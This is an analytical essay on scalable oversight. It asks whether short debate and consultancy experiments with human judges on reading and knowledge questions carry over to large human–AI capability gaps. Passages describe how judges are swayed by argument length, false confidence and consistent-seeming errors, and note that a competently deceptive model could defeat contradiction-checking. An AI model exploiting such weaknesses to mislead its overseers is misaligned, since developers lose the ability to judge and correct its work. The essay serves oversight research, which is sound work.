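# Extrapolating minute-scale judging experiments to large human–AI capability gaps

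## The short experiments and the large gap they are meant to inform

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that seeks ways for people to judge AI work correctly even when the AI is more able than they are. These judgments matter because developers use them to train AI systems. For many tasks nobody can write down a rule that separates good work from bad, so developers ask people to compare or grade a system's answers and then train the system towards the answers people prefer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) warns that a system trained this way may have no standard of truth apart from what people say is best. If people cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the training rewards both.

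People fail to tell them apart for ordinary reasons. Whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and few people know both. Designing the best transit system for a city takes more analysis than one person can do, especially in a short time. Some questions may require deeper expertise than any human has. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the judge and the system being judged. These cases suggest that it may lie in time, information, expertise or reasoning.

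Most of the proposed remedies depend on the hope that checking an argument takes less ability than producing it. Someone who could never have produced an argument may still be able to follow it, test it for consistency and compare parts of it with known facts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes this case for judges who are good enough, but concedes that a weak or biased judge might end up further from the truth than before. Finding out which happens requires experiments with judges.

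### Judges, debaters and advisers

The judge in these experiments is the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, who decides which answer is right. In a debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. The 2019 essay gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has nothing to add and loses. Each debater had a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case, so the judge only had to weigh their points and did not have to think of the passport independently. The essay suggests, only as a hypothesis, that when both debaters argue as well as possible, the most convincing argument is also the true and useful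 one.

In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

The holiday example is a useful illustration but would make a poor experiment, because if the judge picks Bali, nobody can look up whether that was right or say whether the debate helped. To score a judge, experimenters need ground truth, meaning an answer they already know. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests for language models, includes a typical question of the kind they use: why did Syme, a character in a short story, accept the mission with Tate? The correct answer is that he expected to collect a reward. The other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life.

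This requirement means researchers can only score judges on questions with known answers, even though they want to learn about work whose correct answer nobody knows. To get around this, they take a question that some people can answer, then find or create a judge who can't.

In a sandwiching experiment, the experimenters choose a task where the model is more able than the judge but less reliable than experts, and use the experts' answers to check the judge's. For example, a person with no medical training might answer medical exam questions with the help of a chatbot that knows more medicine than he does but makes more mistakes than a doctor. Comparing his answers with doctors' answers shows how well he used the chatbot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried this design on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a timed reading test. It found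 that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided.

The hidden-text design instead keeps the judge ignorant by withholding the source text. Two debaters can read the text, and the judge sees only the quotations they choose to show. In the case of Syme, one debater might quote a passage about payment and the other a passage in which Syme speaks well of Tate, and the judge would have to decide without reading the story. This judge is capable, and could settle the question himself if he had the text and a free hour.

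In 2022, researchers could explain their reliance on such arrangements by the lack of systems that broadly exceeded human abilities, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* named as the main obstacle. The 2019 essay had proposed getting around the same obstacle by having people play the part of the machines. Stronger models remove that obstacle but not the other one, the lack of known correct answers against which to check judgments.

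### QuALITY, the reading test

The story of Syme comes from QuALITY, the dataset behind most of the judging experiments. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could understand long documents, not for debate. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts. Three quarters of the texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The texts run from 1,500 to 6,000 words and average 5,159 tokens, including punctuation marks.

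Twenty-two freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote the questions, earning bonuses for those that were hard but fair. To identify the hard ones, the researchers gave every question to five readers under a time limit. Each reader first saw the question and its four options, then revealed the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and the reader had 5 more seconds to answer. If most of the five answered wrongly, the question went into the hard subset, which makes up 49.9% of the dataset.

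Other readers answered the questions without a time limit. The researchers took the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer as the ground truth, and dropped any question that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Pang and colleagues then gave 367 of the remaining questions to new readers, three per question. The majority answer matched the ground truth 93.5% of the time (89.1% on hard questions and 97.0% on easy ones). Ground truth in QuALITY is therefore agreement among careful readers, and other careful readers sometimes disagree with it, so a judge who scored 90% would be close to the practical ceiling.

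These properties suit the dataset to oversight experiments. Someone with the text and enough time nearly always gets the answer, someone without them often does not, and experimenters can create this gap by hiding the text. The questions also tend to depend on a limited part of the story. Readers rated 81.3% of the hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% as needing a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* likewise reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. A debater can therefore often show the judge the decisive evidence in a few quotations, which may not be possible for a project that took a team of engineers three months.

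### The arithmetic of the two scales

One way to compare an experiment with the situation it is meant to inform is to divide the time needed to do the work unaided by the time the judge has. If reading the text for a QuALITY question would take an hour and the judge has five minutes, this time ratio is 12.

A ratio of 12 is somewhat generous. The hour comes from Pang and colleagues' estimate that their untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each text, but those readers also answered all 20 questions about it and, for each question, three more about its quality. Someone who wanted the answer to a single question would need less time. At an assumed 250 words a minute, reading the longest texts takes 24 minutes and the shortest 6, which lowers the ratio to between about 1 and 5.

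Suppose the same judge had five minutes to assess work that would take an expert three months. Thirteen weeks of 40 hours make 520 hours, or 31,200 minutes, so the ratio of expert time to judging time would be 6,240. That is 520 times the experiment's ratio of 12, or about nine doublings. The judge would need a little over 43 hours, roughly a working week, to bring the ratio back down to 12.

The fraction can't be calculated for reasoning beyond any human, because its numerator is the human time needed to produce the work, and no amount of time is known to be enough. Chess is a mild case. Programs find moves that the best players would not find however long they thought, but a player can still see who wins the game. A long argument in an unfamiliar science might have no such clear outcome by which to judge it.

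A ratio of times also gives little information about the kind of difficulty involved. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has had to deal with this problem because it scores tasks by the time people need for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. It treats a search for small pieces of information in a ten-million-word text the same way. On that view, the 520 hours count in full only if each part of the work depends on what came before. An hour spent reading a story to find the paragraph about Syme's motives is partly a search of this kind.

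Equal multiples of time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. These results are for AI systems doing software tasks, and human judges may behave differently. But if they behave at all similarly, a success at a ratio of 12 on short material is weaker evidence about the next factor of 12 than one would expect from the matching numbers.

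### How long the work already is

Models mostly can't yet complete three months of expert work in one piece, but the work they hand in is already more substantial than the reading test. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. An 80% horizon is stricter and therefore shorter. Both describe how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

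When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The technology writer Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR published a further round of evaluations on 20 November 2026. In the full title of their report on it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new round includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

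The horizons are rough figures even within their range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that, given how much individual people differ, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 16 hours could then be 7 hours or 37. The growth rate is less uncertain, shifting by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that task lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up to roughly one doubling every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Going from 16 hours to 520 requires about five doublings, which would take about 20 months if the faster trend continued.

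Naam doubts that it describes real work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while daily work in a laboratory is messier. Using the companies' own data, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November 2026 report behind the OpenAI figure, estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps on their own) succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

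| Work before the judge | Time a person would need | Time ratio for a judge with five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks inside Google that models complete 80% of the time | 9 minutes | 1.8 |
| Tasks inside OpenAI that models complete 80% of the time (adjusted) | 16 minutes | 3.2 |
| One QuALITY text with its questions | up to 1 hour | 12 |
| Benchmark tasks that Claude Mythos Preview completes 80% of the time | 4 hours | 48 |
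| Research tasks inside OpenAI that agents complete 35% of the time | 4 to 8 hours | 48 to 96 |
| Longest benchmark tasks with reliable measurements | 16 hours | 192 |
| Three months of expert work | 520 hours | 6,240 |

Naam's figures fairly correct claims about what models can do unsupervised, but they do much less to reduce the problem of judging. Low reliability at a given task length makes the judge more necessary, because an agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours still submits something for many of the others, and somebody has to find out which results are sound.

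Length alone does not create the problem either. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check such a proof step by step, so no person had to follow the 11 days of reasoning. Most work can't be checked this way. In METR's November round, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff read and scored the designs by hand. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. These were specialists judging work in their own field, at a level they could match, and judges lose both advantages as the capability gap grows.

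The judges in these experiments had five minutes and a text they could have read within an hour. The question is under what conditions the results still hold for judges who face months of expert work, or reasoning that no person could have produced.

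## What judges given a few minutes have achieved

Experiments with human judges between 2022 and 2026 conflict on whether debate helps. The earliest found no benefit, those from 2023 and 2024 found a large one, and the most recent found a modest benefit or none.

### Debates over a text the judge could open

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue over questions from QuALITY. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a wrong one that earlier readers had found tempting. For each option, a writer wrote an argument of at most 500 characters and picked one to three supporting quotations from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The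 two sides wrote independently, so neither replied to the other.

The 194 judges, all crowdworkers, each had 90 seconds with the whole story, then up to 30 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, with the writers' quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, for a total of about 13,000 judgments on the 1,472 released questions. With the story alone, workers chose correctly 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Quotations raised this to 72% to 74%. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to 68% to 72%.

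Parrish and colleagues gave workers 90 seconds, all of which they would need to read two full-length arguments and their quotations, some 370 words, at 250 words a minute. But the median worker who had the arguments submitted an answer after 57 seconds, and workers who took longer were no more accurate. In a pilot, the researchers found almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though they allow that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Superficial features also swayed the workers. Each extra ten words in an argument made them 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quotation 4.2 points, although the arguments for correct answers were not longer than the others.

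Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that a real exchange would do better, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they had ten writers add rebuttals. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them more time than before, five minutes per judgment, again with the story available. The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly when they saw only quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

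Judges could decline to answer, and those percentages count abstentions as failures. On the questions they answered, judges were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges would earn more on average by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments.

Weak writing probably doesn't explain the result. Team members rated a sample of the arguments, and both the correct and the incorrect sides averaged above seven out of ten. They noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both sides could make a reasonable case on these. A more general explanation is that the judges could look through the story themselves, so to help, the arguments had to add something to what a few well-chosen quotations and a quick search already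 supplied.

### The experiments that found a benefit

Later in 2022, Bowman and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported a better result. People with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people working without it.

The reason for the participants' success may not carry over to stronger models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations from that experiment. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's word on the rest.

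To see how well that strategy can work, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for a score of about 55. The assistant gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person keeps the 40 known answers and copies the assistant on the others, the score is 79, higher than either would get alone, even though the person has not caught any mistakes. The advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. Also, on the reading test, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result.

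*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY again, with the hidden-text design and human debaters. Judges were right about 84% of the time with debate and about 74% with consultancy, in which the assigned answer was correct in half the cases.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated before human judges who could not see the story. The judges reached about 88% accuracy, close to the practical ceiling for QuALITY, compared with 60% for people who answered with neither the story nor a debate.

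Accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates also rose as the debaters became more persuasive. When judges instead heard from a single consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and their accuracy fell, as Recchia and colleagues recount. One would expect this if the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, because nobody is there to object.

### Advisers who are usually right

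Consulting an adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor model of how people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees the answer it favours and knows that its answers are mostly right. Recchia and colleagues modelled their own two studies on this situation, a form of open consultancy.

In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, making 768 judgments. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but could not look anything up. They had no fixed time limit and were told they could spend more than ten minutes on a question. The median was about seven minutes.

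Each participant answered four questions, chosen so that the model was right on three. Anyone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%. Participants began at 55% and finished at 71%, significantly worse than the model alone.

Half of the judges first read arguments that the model wrote for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The judges who read the arguments did better on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

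Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 still reached the right answer. Judging by the conversations, the model had simply given the correct answer this time in 20 of those 72 cases. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies, and in the other 12 the participant had guessed, slipped or known the answer some other way. Skilled questioning therefore corrected about one in five of the model's wrong answers, but participants also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct ones. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently or makes errors that are consistent with one another.

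Their second study gave people more time and access to the open web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for a total of 5,088 judgments. For each question, they read an answer and an argument from GPT-4, whose answers were again correct 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggested lines of research were likely to help, so the study tested fairly weak assistance.

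Another ten people, who used the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the top two did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Doing their own research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed any of the claims supporting it. For example, a wrong diagnosis might come with four true statements about the patient's symptoms, and a reader who checked all four could feel that they had checked the diagnosis. If this is what happened, extra minutes of checking can do harm.

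### Claims about which people already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change. It compared judges who began with mainstream beliefs to judges who began as sceptics, and found that debate did better than consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a similar design with less familiar topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and later decided that such flights were not viable. Two copies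 of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. One pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist.

Each of the two debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate had at most 600 words, which take 2 minutes and 24 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. The experimenters hid no text from the judges, but judges and debaters differed in what they knew. Participants were asked not to consult outside sources, so a judge could not check a claim such as whether Concorde had flown in 1976.

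Five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main one, 92 people each chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who had started with a false belief about the general topic, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

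The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. At the end, 53 of the 92 people were right, and a group that size would do at least as well by guessing about 9% of the time. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to discuss it. Including them gives a little over 320 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped and a more believable estimate of how much.

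Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Eighty people questioned a single adviser assigned either the true statement or the false one, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than among people who read a debate.

Combining judges' votes helped more than having them discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them in threes afterward, and used a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65%. When people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

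The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using sources such as NASA, and no subject expert checked them. They acknowledge that their questions are hard only because the subjects are obscure, since none requires a long chain of reasoning.

### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, a significant gain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 92%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates, though not quite significantly, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped the most, from 72% to 48%.

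Most of these judges already knew the answers, probably from their training data, so a debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. To imitate a mistaken person, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the general topic and answer from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13% before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. These scores may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions as much as how it weighs arguments.

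Panels of models did no better. Seven judges were no more accurate than three, and making three copies of the same model reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Going by these results, a model that scores lower on general tests is a poor substitute for a human judge, because it may already have most of the knowledge that the debate is about.

### Why the results conflict

Hiding the text makes a large difference to how much arguments help. When judges could open the story, they got about three quarters of the questions right without any arguments, and arguments added nothing. When they couldn't, they started near 60% and depended entirely on the debaters for evidence. Debaters in the hidden-text experiments could use verified quotations, so judges knew that the quoted words were in the story. Carro's judges had no such assurance about anything they were told, and they finished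 near 59%, compared with 88% for judges who had verified quotations. The large gains therefore came when judges knew almost nothing at the start and could trust the quotations they were shown. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which used model judges, likewise found no consistent advantage for debate over answering directly when the text wasn't hidden.

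Debater skill evidently affects judges' accuracy less than the material and the available evidence do, at least over the range of debaters tested. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, and the arguments in the 2022 experiments were short and written by freelancers. But Claude Opus 4.5 is far stronger than any model available in early 2024, and judges of its debates were much less accurate.

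The remaining disagreement comes largely from the choice of baseline. Recchia's first group improved by 16 percentage points, from 55% to 71%, but the study counts as a negative result because the model alone scored 75%. Carro's main group also improved by 16 points, from 41% to 58%, and that study counts as a positive result because it compared people with their own scores before the debate. Carro's result would have looked very different against a model baseline, because Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% of the same questions right before it saw any debate. A person who accepted its answers would have beaten the people who read the debates by more than 25 points.

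Ordinary consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always believes the adviser scores only 50% in ordinary consultancy, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, but matches the adviser's own accuracy in open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

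Consultancy also gives the judge only one side of the case, so it is hard to tell from comparing it with debate what the exchange between debaters contributes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of the exchange from the effect of seeing both sides, though with a model as judge. One of its baselines is double consultancy, in which the judge reads independent arguments for both answers.

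| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, nearly all of that gain came from hearing both sides. On hard ones, a little over five points came from hearing both sides and almost four from the debate itself. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. If human judges behave similarly, much of the ten-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found may not come from debaters answering each other.

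Believing the model works very well while it is honest and well informed, but offers no protection when it is neither. Developers want debate for that second case, in which the model may be defending a falsehood and nobody can tell from its past record. An assigned consultant imitates an adviser with no reason to be truthful, while an open consultant imitates today's chatbots. Open consultancy is therefore not necessarily the right baseline, and debate has not necessarily failed. A replacement for plain trust has to be better than an assigned consultant when the model is wrong, without doing too much harm when it is right. Recchia's one-round debate came closest, since it helped on the questions the model got wrong and did no clear harm on the others.

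### The gaps the experiments covered

The time ratio allows a rough comparison of these experiments. For QuALITY, the figures below assume a generous hour to read a story. For Carro's claims, they assume that 20 minutes of searching online would settle the question, which is probably an overestimate for most of them. For the questions on law, medicine and Lojban, they use the 20 minutes that Recchia's web researchers spent. Those researchers were right only 73% of the time, so 20 minutes was plainly not enough and the true ratio is higher. These judges lacked training, which is hard to measure in minutes.

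Even so, the experiments cover a narrow range of ratios. The highest is 40, in the experiment where workers had 90 seconds and the arguments did not help. No experiment that found a benefit clearly exceeded 12. The ratio of 6,240 for three months of expert work is more than 150 times the highest ratio tested and more than 500 times the highest ratio at which an experiment found a benefit.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Judge's time per question | Time ratio | Accuracy | Baseline |
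|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn debate, Parrish and colleagues | Time to read the story | 90 seconds | 40 | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations only |
| Two-turn debate, Parrish and colleagues | Time to read the story | 5 minutes | 12 | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
| Human debaters, Michael and colleagues | The story | – | 12 if the judge takes 5 minutes | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Model debaters, Khan and colleagues | The story | – | 12 if the judge takes 5 minutes | 88% | 60% with no story or debate |
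| Chat with a model, Recchia and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 7 minutes | At least 3 | 71% | 75% for the model alone |
| Web research with guidance, Recchia and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 20 minutes | At least 1 | 73% | 74% without guidance |
| Debate on technology, Carro and colleagues | Factual knowledge | About 2.4 minutes | Up to 8 | 58% | 41% before the debate |

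## What it would mean for the results to hold at any scale

Scale invariance is the claim that a result found at a small capability gap also holds at a large one. It has at least four versions, which differ in strength, and some contradict each other. Evidence for one version may not support another.

### Four versions of the claim

The time-ratio version holds that a judge's accuracy depends only on the time ratio. A judge with five minutes for an hour's reading should then be right as often as a judge with 43 hours for three months of engineering, since both ratios are about 12. An experiment would refute this if accuracy changed when the work was made much longer but the method and ratio stayed the same. Taken literally, the claim is already false, because accuracy after a debate at a ratio of roughly 12 ranged from 72% to 88%, depending on the design of the experiment. It can hold only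 when the method, the kind of material and the rule about what the judge may see all stay the same.

The ability-difference version replaces time with skill. Elo, the rating scale used in chess, illustrates this because the expected result of a game depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points in 11 games, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,400 or 2,000 and 2,400. If oversight works the same way, a weak judge and an excellent judge will be equally accurate when the debaters are better than the judge by the same small margin. Experimenters could refute this by raising the ability of judge and debaters equally and finding that accuracy changed. It might change if, for example, a research-level proof has more places to hide an error than a school exercise, even from a proportionally better judge.

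These two versions agree only if every doubling of time adds the same amount of ability. A fixed time ratio would then mean a fixed difference in ability, because log(T/t) = log T − log t. Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems rises unevenly with task length, which gives some reason to doubt that each doubling adds the same amount.

A weaker version of the claim is only that the ranking of methods stays the same, even if accuracy falls. For example, judges might be 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy in a short experiment, but only 55% and 52% accurate at a large capability gap. The ranking would still hold. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that relative results may be more likely than absolute ones to carry over to advanced AI. Relative results would help a developer choose between methods but not decide whether to rely on the better one, since a judge with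 55% accuracy would still reward the wrong answer 45 times in 100. The claim would be refuted if a method that was more accurate than another at a small gap became less accurate than it at a larger one.

The ranking also depends on how researchers score the methods. Accepting the model's answer without checking it gives accurate results only while the model is honest, so this method's rank could change even if the capability gap stayed the same. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it defended the correct one over 90% of the time.

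They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth, instead of measuring accuracy. If a judge gives the answer the model argues for a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the score is zero. A ranking by this score is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on how often today's models happen to be truthful.

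The last version is the threshold model, which Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They think of debate as an amplifier. Judges above some level of ability would follow the honest debater's corrections and improve, while judges below it would fall for arguments that play on their biases and do worse. If people are above the threshold, stronger debaters are no threat and may even help. Irving and Askell call the model "only intuition". They add that the range of ability between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

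Debates that reliably helped weaker judges and harmed stronger ones would refute the threshold model. Carro's experiments come close to showing this if ability means already knowing the answers. People who started at 41% improved, while Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 85%, seemed to get worse. But the essay distinguishes knowledge from skill at evaluating arguments, and Carro and colleagues did not measure that skill separately. Unless researchers choose a measure of ability and a class of questions in advance, they can reconcile the model with almost any result by moving the threshold.

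The threshold model also conflicts with the ability-difference version. If the judge and debaters all gain the same amount of ability, the difference between them stays the same, but the judge could cross the threshold, which would change the effect from harmful to beneficial.

### The argument and its premises

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, describes extrapolation as an inference from an effect measured in one population to a conclusion about another, using assumptions about how the two are related. Here the measured effect is that some methods make judges more accurate about short texts when they have a few minutes. It takes four premises to conclude from this that the same methods will let people judge months of expert work, or reasoning that no human could produce.

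1. A judge who is short of time behaves like a judge who is short of ability. Most experimenters created the gap by withholding time or text from people who could have answered the question with both.
2. Debaters can reduce long reasoning to steps that a person can check in minutes. Otherwise, a judge who copes well with a few quotations may be lost in an argument 500 times longer.
3. Widening the gap changes accuracy gradually and predictably. No experiment that found a benefit clearly exceeded a time ratio of 12, so everything beyond that is a projection.
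4. The true side keeps its advantage when developers train models to convince. The models that argued before human judges had mostly followed instructions to persuade and had not learned from thousands of those judges' verdicts.

The versions of scale invariance rely on these premises to different degrees.

| Version | Lack of time resembles lack of ability | Long reasoning reduces to short steps | Accuracy changes gradually | The true side survives training |
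|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on the time ratio | Needed if the judge lacks ability | Needed | Needed for untested ratios | Needed |
| Accuracy depends on the ability difference | Needed | Needed | Needed for untested differences | Needed |
| The ranking of methods stays the same | Needed for the order only | Needed if methods rely on it unequally | Not needed | Needed for the order only |
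| Threshold model | Needed to tell which side of the threshold people are on | Needed | Not needed | True above the threshold, false below it |

If the time-ratio version is right, gradual change isn't needed as long as the judge gets 43 hours instead of five minutes, which keeps the ratio at 12. But the judge must then be able to use 43 hours as effectively as five minutes, which is plausible if the work divides into short steps and much less plausible if it doesn't.

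The ranking of methods can hold even if accuracy suddenly collapses, provided that the better method's accuracy doesn't fall further than the others'. But debate relies more than consultancy on reducing a dispute to something the judge can check. If long reasoning is hard to reduce in this way, debate could lose its lead.

In the threshold model, unlike the others, the true side's advantage has to be determined separately for each group of judges. Anyone using the model still needs to know that judges above the threshold for a five-minute argument are also above it for a long one.

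Khosrowi points out that predicting the size of an effect generally requires stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one. Claiming that debate will still help somewhat therefore requires weaker assumptions than claiming that judges will still be right 84% of the time.

### Two curves through the same points

The premise that accuracy changes predictably is hard to support with results from a narrow range. Suppose, for example, that judges are right 84% of the time at a time ratio of 3 and 78% at a ratio of 12, two doublings higher.

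One researcher assumes that judges' accuracy falls by 3 percentage points each time the ratio of expert time to judging time doubles. If a judge has five minutes to assess three months of expert work, the ratio is 6,240, about nine doublings above 12. She therefore subtracts 27 points and predicts 51% accuracy, hardly better than guessing between two answers.

Her colleague assumes that accuracy falls towards a floor of 76% and that the excess over the floor halves each time the ratio doubles. The excess is 8 points at a ratio of 3, 4 points at 6 and 2 points at 12, so his curve also passes exactly through both results. At a ratio of 6,240 the excess is less than a hundredth of a point, so he predicts 76%.

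The two results give no reason to prefer either prediction, though the method is worthless if one is right and works almost as well as it did in the laboratory if the other is. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, warn about this kind of inference in statistics generally. They write that conclusions drawn far from the data can rest largely on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions", even when the models fit well.

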